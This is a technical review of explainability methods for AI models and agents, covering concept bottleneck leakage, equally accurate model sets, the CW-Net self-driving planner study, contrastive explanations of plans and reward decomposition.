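Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used three random numbers to demonstrate the problem. The answer is "yes" if at least two of them are positive, so the natural concepts are whether each number is positive. They left out the concept for the third number. If the first two numbers have the same sign, the two remaining concepts determine the answer. If the signs differ, the answer depends on the third number, and the two concepts give no information about it.

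A model that uses only these two concepts can score at most 0.875 on the usual measure, which is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Among the "yes" cases, half have both numbers positive and half have only one. Among the "no" cases, half have neither positive and half have one. A pair ties only if both cases have exactly one positive number, which happens a quarter of the time. The model can rank all the other pairs correctly, so the maximum is 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. A network that received the true concept values reached 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts scored 0.999, so information about the third number must have passed through its two concept scores.

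A score between 0 and 1 has plenty of room for this. Suppose the model uses four values for "first number positive":

| | Third number positive | Third number negative |
|---|---|---|
| First number positive | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| First number negative | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The score is always right when rounded to yes or no, but the decision part receives the unrounded score, from which it can also recover the sign of the third number. In the bottleneck that Mahinpei and colleagues trained, the leakage was less exact, but each score still predicted the missing concept clearly better than chance. They then added an unlabeled neuron, hoping it would encode the missing concept so that the others would not, but this did not work consistently.

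Leakage can occur even if the concept part is never trained on the task. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained one network to score handwritten digits for "is a four" and "is a five", and a second to tell from these two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept values were useless and guessing would be right half the time. The second network was right 69 percent of the time. It could do better than guessing because a score for "four" also reflects how much a digit resembles a four, which differs between a nine and a two.

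The same thing happens with medical images. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottlenecks with a single concept on the knee x-rays. A model that received the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint bottlenecks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, far too low to come from the one concept alone. Saliency maps for the concept "wing pattern" also covered the whole bird instead of the wing. This is weaker evidence because such maps have general problems, and the researchers themselves doubt that existing map methods suit bottlenecks.

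### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(a, b) is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, also in bits.

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

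CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the two true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. The maximum with 0 is used because a predicted concept that reveals less than the true one indicates poor learning, not leakage.

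In the three-number example, the answer is "yes" half the time, so H(y) is 1 bit. If the first number is positive, the answer is "yes" three times out of four, so the true concept provides 0.19 bits about the answer. The four-valued score in the table reveals the signs of the first and third numbers. When these signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the score provides 0.5 bits. The CTL for this concept is 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31. Now suppose the score for the second number leaks the third in the same way. Each score then contains 2 bits, and they share 1 bit, which gives 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The true concepts are independent, so the ICL is also 0.5.

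In real models the scores vary continuously, so Parisini and colleagues have to estimate these quantities. To test whether leakage affects corrections, they replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a decision part trained on true concepts. Two bottlenecks trained on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task. After the replacement, one lost no accuracy and the other fell to about 33 percent. The second model's concepts had all been right already, so the "corrections" only removed the extra information it had stored in the scores. A user could not have predicted this drop by checking the model's accuracy beforehand.

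In eight sets of experiments, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The range was similar for ICL, but the correlation for an older measure was as low as −0.06. The correlation was weakest for photographs of skin lesions, so a low leakage score does not guarantee that corrections will work for these images. Since the scores can be calculated for each concept, they could at least indicate which corrections are risky.

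### Why models leak and whether they should

Parisini and colleagues then varied the design of the models to see what increases leakage, and identified four causes:

- *Too little weight on the concepts.* Raising λ reduces leakage, but in ordinary joint bottlenecks it levels off above zero. If λ is too high, the model may fail to learn the task, and leakage can rise again.
- *Scores with too much room.* A yes-or-no concept needs one bit. Probabilities can carry more than that, and unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities did.
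- *Missing concepts.* The researchers removed some of the concepts and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- *A decision part that is too simple.* If the answer depends on combinations of concepts and the decision part can only add them up, the model tends to store the combinations in the scores. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause complicates explanation. A weighted sum is the easiest decision part for people to follow, but making the decision part simple enough to read can make the scores that go into it less trustworthy.

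In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. If it does, a doctor's correction to the grade changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

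One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no and train the parts independently. Both leakage scores were close to zero for these "hard" bottlenecks. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the data, so a decision part may still use combinations of concepts as a code for other information. Rounding also limits accuracy if concepts are missing. A decision part given the true values of 10 of the 18 concepts for skin lesions was right only 84 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with all 18. Parisini and colleagues recommend first checking how well a decision part can do with the true concepts. If none can do well and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the task does not suit a bottleneck.

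Espinosa Zarlenga considers this too strict. Concept lists nearly always leave something out, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information another way. The paper argues that some leakage is benign because it raises accuracy without making corrections less effective, and that designers can encourage this kind by training the model to do well when all its concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a model exploit accidental patterns in the data, but considers this a problem of neural networks in general.

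The disagreement is partly about what users want from a bottleneck. Benign leakage is worth accepting for a doctor who wants her corrections to improve the result. It is less acceptable for a doctor who wants to know the reasons for a decision, because the concept scores then leave out part of what produced it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a bottleneck without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for hard bottlenecks, whose predictions may be poor but follow entirely from the concept values shown to the user.

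Good results after corrections can also be misleading. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Their accuracy on the bird photographs hardly changed when researchers removed up to 90 percent of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors carry a lot of information about the answer. In two of five datasets, the vector for the concept's true state carried more of this information than the other. A correction can therefore improve the result by selecting the vector that carries more information about the answer, even if the concept's meaning plays little part.

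### Choosing among equally accurate bottlenecks

Training normally produces one model, and the user has to accept its reasons or ask for another. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, produce several bottlenecks at once that are about equally accurate but use different concepts. "Rashomon set" is the usual name for all the models whose loss is within a small margin of a good reference model. Feng and colleagues set the margin at roughly 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on both the concepts and the task. The full set is far too large to compute, so they train ten members of it by minimising

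(largest task loss) + λ × (largest concept loss) − α × (average difference between the models' concept scores)

The first two terms keep even the worst of the ten models accurate, and the third increases the differences between their concept scores. All ten share one frozen network and differ in small added modules, so on a dataset of animal photographs the method needed 7.6 percent of the memory required to train ten full models.

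The ten most important concepts from each animal model included 59 different concepts in total, compared with 43 for ordinary models trained from different random starting points. One model recognised beavers largely by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied more on their small size and gnawing teeth. Feng and colleagues imagine a user who sees that a model relies heavily on "jungle" to recognise deer. Instead of retraining it, she can switch to another model that relies on "jungle" less.

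She could also choose a model by another standard, such as how evenly it performs across groups of people. In a test with photographs of faces, ten models predicted wavy hair with similar accuracy, but the gap between groups in how often a model recognised it correctly ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Users can also take part without choosing a model. When the models' predictions for an image differ, the system can ask an expert whether a concept is present and give more weight to the models consistent with the answer. On one type of skin lesion, this method needed fewer questions than a similar system built on a single model and was more accurate on the cases it decided.

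This lets users influence the reasons a model uses, within the range that training happened to produce. All ten models learned from the same concept labels, so two that got every concept right could differ only in the size of their scores and in how the decision part weights them. The size of a score can also carry leaked information, so a user who picks the model with the most sensible list of concepts should check it for leakage before trusting the list. Feng and colleagues also warn that a company could pick whichever model has the most presentable reasons. They suggest fixing the criteria beforehand and publishing the whole set of models along with the chosen one.

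### A bottleneck in a self-driving car

In September 2026, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a paper in *Nature* on CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a bottleneck they had installed in a real car. They had described the method earlier in a preprint, and the two versions report different studies with people.

The car's planner is a neural network that decides where to drive next. It gives each possible trajectory a reward and picks the one with the highest. The researchers had trained it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of human driving. Let z(s, τ) be the network's activations just before its final layer, for a situation s and a trajectory τ. The original planner calculates the reward in one step:

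R(s, τ) = r(z(s, τ))

CW-Net replaces the final layer r with a concept classifier g and a new reward layer f:

c(s, τ) = g(z(s, τ))

R′(s, τ) = f(c(s, τ))

The researchers train g to recognise labelled concepts such as "close to cyclist" and f to predict driving decisions. They train the two together, as in joint training of a bottleneck, but keep everything before g frozen. They used 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which covers the *Nature* version. A display shows the concept scores while the car drives.

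Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports a difference in driving ability of less than 1 percent in a comparison with leading driving algorithms. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, also calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final layer acts only on the concepts. That holds for the rebuilt planner. MIT News goes further and says that the method leaves the original model unaltered, but this is true only of the frozen layers, because the layer that used to choose the trajectory is gone. Two planners with nearly the same benchmark score can still choose differently in a given situation, or choose the same trajectory for different reasons, as the bottlenecks of Feng and colleagues do. CW-Net's explanations are about the right planner while CW-Net is driving the car, but they may no longer apply if the company goes back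 to the original.

The concept scores were often wrong. In the preprint, the classifier had a recall of 77 percent, so it recognised about three quarters of the concepts that were present. Its precision was 23 percent, so when it reported a concept, the concept was absent more than three times out of four. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.31. The *Nature* version also reports classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. A score can be part of a faithful explanation, in the sense that it drives the decision, even when its label misdescribes the road.

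There is also reason to suspect leakage. The new reward layer has to rank trajectories that may differ only slightly in speed or steering, using only the concept scores. If those scores carried only the information in labels like "approaching stopped vehicle", they would hardly be enough to drive almost as well as before. The design also trains the classifier together with the driving task and uses probabilities as scores, both of which Parisini and colleagues connect with leakage. Their two measures could show how much of the driving depends on the labelled meaning of the scores.

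### What the drivers learned

In some of the road tests, a safety driver was wrong about why the car behaved as it did. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which ruled out the driver's explanation. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its training data. The result is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, since other information might have leaked into the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and raised it. A more direct test would be to set this score to zero, as Koh and colleagues do with theirs, and see whether the car still stops.

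The cyclist test mattered more for safety. The car always stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the driver inferred that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more careful. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that the car stopped only because its emergency brakes came on. According to The Rundown, the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists.

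The display was useful here although it did not explain the stop. The emergency brakes are outside the planner, so no concept score could have shown why the car stopped. The driver saw that a concept she would have expected was missing. Because the classifier's recall was 77 percent, a low score could also have been an ordinary mistake, and the researchers needed further analysis to find the cause. The preprint describes a third situation, with parked cars, in which the explanation again corrected a driver's inaccurate understanding of the planner.

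The track tests covered only a few situations, so the team also ran studies online. In the preprint's study, 120 participants rated how far they agreed with a wrong belief about the car. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the average participant with explanations agreed less than about 94 percent of those without them did. However, people who give up a wrong belief may still not know what the car will do next.

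The studies in the *Nature* version come closer to testing that. The Rundown describes one with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another with 99 participants that compared the concept display with a display of speed and steering. The comparison is fair because both groups received extra information about the car. People with the concept display predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events. The recordings came from public roads where a person was driving, and none of the studies shows that the display would prevent crashes. The team says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, which is a drawback for someone who may have to brake.

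The drivers had their own beliefs about the car, but the researchers had chosen the concepts used in these tests. A driver who suspected that wet roads caused planner errors could not have asked about them unless "wet road" was already on the list. Adding it would take labelled scenes and new training, though only for the last two layers. Even then, it can fail if the frozen layers lack information about the concept. For example, more labelled cyclists would not have given this planner a reliable "close to cyclist" score, because it received no information about cyclists.

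## Answering "why not my plan?" in the user's own terms

Adding a user's concept to CW-Net requires new training. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that takes in a user's concepts without changing the agent. The agent presents a plan, and the user proposes the plan she thinks it should have followed, called the foil. The system then has to show, in her terms, that the foil would fail or would cost more than the agent's plan. If neither is true, the agent could switch to the foil.

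The method needs a model of the task that gives the resulting situation and the cost of any action. This can be a simulator or a neural network, and the user never has to read it. Her concepts are facts about a situation, such as "on a ladder" or "holding the key". She can supply examples with and without each concept, and a classifier learns to recognise it from them.

### Finding what the foil lacks

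The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character has to reach a key. The agent plans to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't move left instead of jumping. A simulation shows that moving left fails, but not which of the user's concepts explains why.

The system looks for a precondition, a concept that must be present for the action to work. Only a missing precondition can explain the failure, so the search starts with every concept that was absent when the step failed. Suppose there are three: "skull not on left", "holding the key" and "on the top platform". The system takes random walks from situations in the plan or the foil and tries moving left along the way.

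- On the top platform, the character can move left without the key, so the system drops "holding the key".
- On the lowest level, with the skull further away, the character can also move left, so the system drops "on the top platform".
- "Skull not on left" is present every time the move works, so it stays.

The user learns that moving left failed because "skull not on left" was false. To find this precondition, the system uses only situations in which the move succeeds, since a failed move may have failed for another reason. The system reports only one missing precondition even if there are several, because research on human explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers.

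Another user asks why the agent doesn't attack the skull, an action that the researchers added to the game for illustration. This foil works but costs more. To explain it, the system looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost:

minimum cost(C, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any situation where all the concepts in C are present

The explanation gives a set of concepts for each step of the foil, chosen so that the steps' minimum costs total more than the cost of the agent's plan. The search starts with one concept per step and allows more only if needed. Here one is enough, because attacking when "skull on left" is true costs at least 500. The user still doesn't know whether the 500 represents danger or lost time, the sort of question reward decomposition addresses.

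The system estimates each minimum from the situations it has sampled. A situation outside the sample might have a lower cost, so if the classifiers are right, the estimate can be too high but never too low. Sampling too little therefore makes the foil look worse than it is, which favours the agent's own plan.

### How sure the system is

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's concepts can easily feed her confirmation biases. If all her concepts are about skulls, every answer will be about skulls. They therefore calculate how likely it is that a concept really is a precondition. Let q be the current probability and p the share of all situations in which the concept is present. Each time the action works in a situation with the concept, the probability rises to

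q′ = q / (q + p(1 − q))

A true precondition is always present when the action works, whereas an irrelevant concept is present only by coincidence, with probability p. Suppose the probability that a concept is a precondition starts at q = 0.5. For a concept found in 20 percent of situations, it rises to 0.83 after one success and 0.9997 after five. For a concept found in 99.95 percent of situations, it reaches only 0.51 after a hundred.

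"Skull not on left" is a very common concept, because the skull is rarely right beside the character. Sreedharan and colleagues tested four foils in the game, and the search found the right precondition each time. But its average confidence was barely above 0.5 for three of them and 0.86 for the fourth. It selected the right preconditions because the probability of every other candidate had fallen below a cutoff of 0.01. The system is supposed to withhold explanations below a chosen confidence threshold, and a threshold of 0.9 would have blocked all four correct answers.

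### When the vocabulary runs out

If the search eliminates every concept, the system signals that the user's vocabulary is insufficient. Someone who had named only the key and the top platform would get this signal instead of a false reason. A bottleneck that lacks a concept gives no such warning. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system then highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter and ask the user for concepts about them, which it would test in the same way.

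The signal can be a false alarm. In the game, some classifiers missed a precondition that was present, so the basic search eliminated the right answer and found nothing. The researchers therefore switched to the version with probabilities.

The search can also fail to return an empty set when the vocabulary is too small. Suppose an irrelevant concept was absent when the step failed but is present in 99 percent of situations. It has a 37 percent chance of being present in all of 100 independent samples and so surviving the basic search. A concept that always accompanies the real cause will survive no matter how many samples the system takes. An empty set is therefore stronger evidence that the vocabulary is too small than a surviving concept is that the vocabulary is large enough.

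Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a sufficient vocabulary always exists if there are finitely many situations and actions. However, their proof gives each situation its own concept, so it doesn't guarantee concepts that a person would recognise.

### True of the task or of the agent

These explanations describe the agent's model of the task, but they explain its choice only if the agent reasons correctly from that model. A planner that searches the model for the lowest-cost route does this, but a learned policy may not. Suppose the delivery robot has an accurate simulator of the building, but its policy network avoids the short corridor because of glare. The system could correctly tell the office manager that the short corridor has a higher cost when people are around, but the robot would have avoided it even if no one were there.

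Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people could then place undeserved trust in the agent. They also describe a more modest use, in which the explanation only shows why one plan is better than another under the model, regardless of how the agent chose. This is enough for a user who is planning with the agent, but not for one who wants to predict what the agent will do.

### What the user studies measured

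For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers chose the concepts themselves. For two variants of *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, they asked graduate students to play and then name concepts that mattered for particular actions. In one variant, turning on a switch lowered the cost of pushing. In the other, pushing from certain pink cells had a cost of 10 instead of 1. Six students named 25 different concepts for the switch variant, and seven named 38 for the pink-cell variant.

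The researchers left out a few of the students' suggestions that they could not make sense of. They wrote scripts to find examples of the others, and these scripts determined what the students' words meant. The experiments used 18 and 32 concepts, and the search found the right explanation for both variants.

In a preference study, people compared an explanation that named a concept with a shorter one that gave only the failed step or the cost of each step. They preferred the concept explanation in 19 of 20 cases for failures and 16 of 20 for costs. The paper's appendix, however, gives 14 of 20 for costs, which would not be a statistically significant majority (p = 0.12 in a two-sided binomial test). The study shows which explanations people find useful, but not whether they learn from them.

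Another study tested learning with a version of *Sokoban* in which pushing was impossible until a switch was on. Players who tried an impossible action saw an explanation and had to start again. The explanation named the missing precondition for 23 people, while 25 others saw a saliency map whose highlighted area included the switch. The first group finished in 43.8 seconds on average, compared with 134.2 for the second, and needed 36 steps rather than 53.

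This is a large difference, but the first group was given a rule of the game in words, while the second had to guess it from a highlighted picture. The players were solving the puzzle themselves, so the study measured their understanding of the task, not of an agent. None of them had supplied the concepts, so the study can't show whether people learn more from explanations in their own terms than in someone else's. The researchers also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants had not reported looking at the explanation. If people were more likely to ignore one type of explanation, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

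### Concepts that also train the agent

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim argue that facts like "skull on left" are too low-level for explaining an agent's behaviour. They think a concept should come from human knowledge of the domain, apply to many situations and relate to progress towards the goal. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but a knight's position on the board does not.

Their system has two neural networks. One turns a move, represented by the situations before and after it, into a point s in a shared space, and the other turns a written explanation into a point e. Training minimises the average of

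(‖s − e‖ − y)²

Here ‖s − e‖ is the distance between the points, and y is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. To explain a new move, the system picks the nearest explanation from a fixed list, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". It ranked the right explanation first 88 percent of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft.

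The system uses the same match to determine when to give the agent extra reward during training. In Connect 4, a move that makes three in a row earns 1 point, and one that blocks an opponent's win earns 5. With these rewards, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate. In Lunar Lander, it learned about as well as with an existing reward function designed by experts.

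The researchers tested the explanations by having novices play three scored games, watch an expert player, and play three more. In Connect 4, with 15 people in each of five groups, scores rose by 0.22 on average with the system's explanations and fell by 0.04 without explanations. Explanations that gave only the move or its estimated value did not help.

In the *Lunar Lander* study, which had seven groups of 15 people, the concept explanations at first helped no more than giving no explanations. They listed so many benefits of each engine burst that the important ones were hard to pick out. Scores improved significantly only when the system showed just the most urgent concepts, using thresholds set by an expert, and grouped repeated actions. People in every group, including those who saw no explanations, tended to believe they had improved.

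The scores came from the reward functions used to train the agent. In Connect 4, a player who learned to make three in a row could score higher without winning more often. The participants also didn't know that the expert player was an AI, so the study provides little evidence about whether they understood an AI. The explanations don't depend on the agent's reasoning, because the system uses only the state of the game before and after a move. It would give the same reason if a beginner had made that move by accident. Experts define all the concepts, so users cannot add their own.

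*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people understand the agents. Participants answered prediction questions about a team of four agents on a search-and-rescue task. They answered significantly more of them correctly with the new explanations than with those from a baseline method, including for "why not" questions.

### Choosing concepts that matter to the decision

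A vocabulary may be good enough to answer one question but too limited to describe the whole policy. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) consider a set of concepts inadequate if it merges situations that need different actions. They measure the problem by ε, the largest difference in any action's value between two situations with the same concepts. Suppose the robot has no concept for a wet floor, and the short corridor is worth −6 when dry and −14 when wet. The robot's concepts then can't distinguish the two situations, so ε is at least 8.

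If ε is small, an agent that decides from the concepts alone can do almost as well as the best possible agent. It loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee is loose, since the limit is 200ε when γ is 0.9. The algorithm of Raman and colleagues selects a small set of concepts from a longer list written by people or a language model. It chooses them to help the agent perform well, so it may leave out the concept a user wants to ask about.

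Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* that concept-based models for sequential decisions, including *State2Explanation*, usually lack a formal causal analysis. Their design resembles the CW-Net planner in the self-driving car, but its training penalises crediting a concept with a decision it did not produce. Switching on an absent concept should leave the output unchanged, and the separate effects of the concepts that are present should add up to the expert's action.

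Each concept in this design is a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows what form it takes. The direction of a "left turn" vector could therefore encode how sharp the turn is. This makes the concepts more expressive but leaves more room for leakage.

### Who chooses the foil

Users don't always spell out a complete alternative plan. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, build one from a partial question, such as why the agent didn't go right until it reached a wall. They add a bonus to the agent's value estimates for the actions the user mentioned:

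Q_foil(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

The bonus is just large enough to make the agent prefer those actions, and it gets smaller further from the current situation. The system then simulates both policies and reports how their consequences differ, for example that one leads into a trap. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action.

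If the user doesn't state the foil, the system has to guess it, and a wrong guess can remove the part of the answer she needed. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied agents that choose actions based on explicitly programmed beliefs and goals. Such an agent gives six reasons when asked why it fetched its own staff card to get coffee. When asked why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, it gives two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

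In one test scenario, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, probably because tossing wasn't the alternative (the "foil") they had in mind. Across 104 responses, people trusted the agents more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil.

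Language models could help users do this, or guess the foil for them. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports finding no earlier research on whether models' interpretations of such questions match the foils that people infer. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate between users and a planning program. If a user asks why a family's afternoon plan has no time for cooking, the program finds the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be met, and the language model explains that cooking clashes with the children's match.

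In a study with 131 people, those who could ask questions in their own words found the explanations more helpful than those who chose from templates. But their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 out of 27 compared with 20.5. They picked 62 percent of their questions from the language model's suggestions, which Fouilhé and colleagues had added because lay users in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. The system can turn a new goal described in everyday language into one the planner can use, but the researchers switched this off so that everyone would solve the same problem. Participants could therefore phrase their own questions, but only about goals the researchers had already defined.

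## Explaining choices by goal priorities

The player who learned that attacking the skull carried a penalty of at least 500 could not tell whether the 500 stood for danger or for lost time. Reward decomposition addresses this by splitting an agent's reward into named parts and estimating the value of each part separately. A user can then see which goals counted for a choice and which against it. It is less clear whether users can also put their own priorities into the explanation.

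### One value for each goal

Designers often build a reward from several sources. An agent in a strategy game may gain points for damaging enemies and lose points for damaging allies, but ordinary training uses only the total. Researchers first separated these rewards to speed up learning. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used the separate rewards to explain choices in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed the method further in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

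The agent learns one value function for each named part. Qᵢ(s, a) works like Q(s, a) but counts only rewards of type i. The parts of the reward add up to the whole reward, so their values add up too:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. To explain why it chose a over b, the system subtracts the values part by part:

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)

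A positive Δᵢ is an advantage of a, and a negative one is a disadvantage. Suppose the delivery robot has five goals and takes the long route instead of the short one:

| Goal | Long route minus short route |
|---|---|
| Safety | +7 |
| Parcel care | +4 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Time | −5 |
| Energy | −3 |
| Total | +4 |

The advantages add up to 12 and the disadvantages to 8, so the long route wins by 4.

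### The smallest set of reasons that suffices

Five numbers are easy to read, but some agents have many more goals. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a reward for the video game *Dota 2* with over ten parts. They therefore shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation. Let d be the total size of the disadvantages:

d = sum of |Δᵢ| over all parts with Δᵢ < 0

The first half of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

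MSX⁺ = smallest set of parts whose Δᵢ add up to more than d

For the robot, d is 8. Safety alone gives 7, which is too little, but safety and parcel care together give 11, so the explanation can leave out comfort.

The second half shows why the first can't be any shorter. Let v be the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest of them:

MSX⁻ = smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than v

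Without parcel care, v is 7. Time accounts for only 5, so MSX⁻ needs both time and energy, which add up to 8. The manager learns that safety and parcel care together outweighed the extra time and energy, and that safety alone would not have been enough. If an action is at least as good as the alternative on every goal, both sets are empty.

Erwig and colleagues tested the length of these explanations using an agent that collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. Its reward had nine parts, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one situation, a single fruit explained why moving right was better than moving left, because its advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Explaining why right was better than up took three fruits, with a combined advantage of 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. Over all pairs of actions, one part of the reward was enough to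 explain the choice in the vast majority of cases.

The explanation also depends on how the designers divided the reward. If they had combined parcel care and energy into "running costs", that part would have had a difference of +1. The disadvantages would have fallen to 5, and safety alone would have been sufficient. The robot's choice and the total would not change, but the manager would no longer see that energy counted against the long route. She can choose which two actions to compare, but the designers fix the list of goals before training. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest asking users which parts they would find meaningful, but leave this to future work.

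### Changing a priority only in the explanation

Readers can easily mistake the differences for goal priorities. A safety advantage of 7 could mean that the long route avoids 0.35 expected collisions weighted at 20 points each, or 0.7 weighted at 10 points each. Someone who sees only the 7 cannot tell how much weight the agent gives each collision. Septon and colleagues encountered this problem with the game *Pacman*. One of their agents earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many.

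Now suppose the manager thinks time should count double, and the software lets her change its weight in the explanation. The time difference becomes −10 and the total falls from +4 to −1. The revised total favours the short route, so it no longer explains the robot's choice. Instead, it shows which route she would have chosen given the robot's estimates. If time has w times its original weight, the total is 9 − 5w, so the short route is preferred when w exceeds 1.8.

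To make her priority true of the robot, engineers have to change how it decides. They could have it choose the action with the highest weighted sum

w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

With w = 2 for time and 1 for everything else, the robot would take the short route here. However, each Qᵢ is still estimated as if the robot will follow its old policy after this step. If the estimates are accurate, the new rule serves the manager's priorities at least as well as the old policy, but retraining might find a better policy. Another option is to train several policies in advance. As Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Navigating Trade-offs*, multi-objective reinforcement learning produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, from which a user could pick.

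### Values that fit the agent's actual behaviour

Each part's value is a forecast, and it can be wrong if training assumes behaviour that the agent won't follow. After each step, the algorithm moves Qᵢ(s, a) towards

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

Here rᵢ is the reward of type i, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the algorithm assumes will come next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three choices of a′:

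- Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) uses the best next action for part i alone, so each part assumes that the agent will serve only that goal.
- Decomposed SARSA uses the action that the agent takes next during training, which is sometimes a random one for exploration.
- Decomposed Q-learning uses the action with the highest total over all parts, which is what the finished agent would do.

Decomposed Q-learning provably converges to the correct value for every part, under standard conditions, if the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, so network versions were tested in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. Decomposed Q-learning and SARSA ended with almost exactly the right values, while HRA's values were far off.

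The HRA agent also behaved strangely. It stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and kept moving right into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game at once. The value for gold was calculated as if the agent could still fetch the gold after bumping into the wall, and the value for treasure as if it could still take the treasure. Together, these values gave the useless move a higher score than stepping up to the treasure. A chart of them is faithful in the sense that it correctly shows what produced the choice. But a user who reads the gold bar as a forecast will wrongly expect the agent to collect gold.

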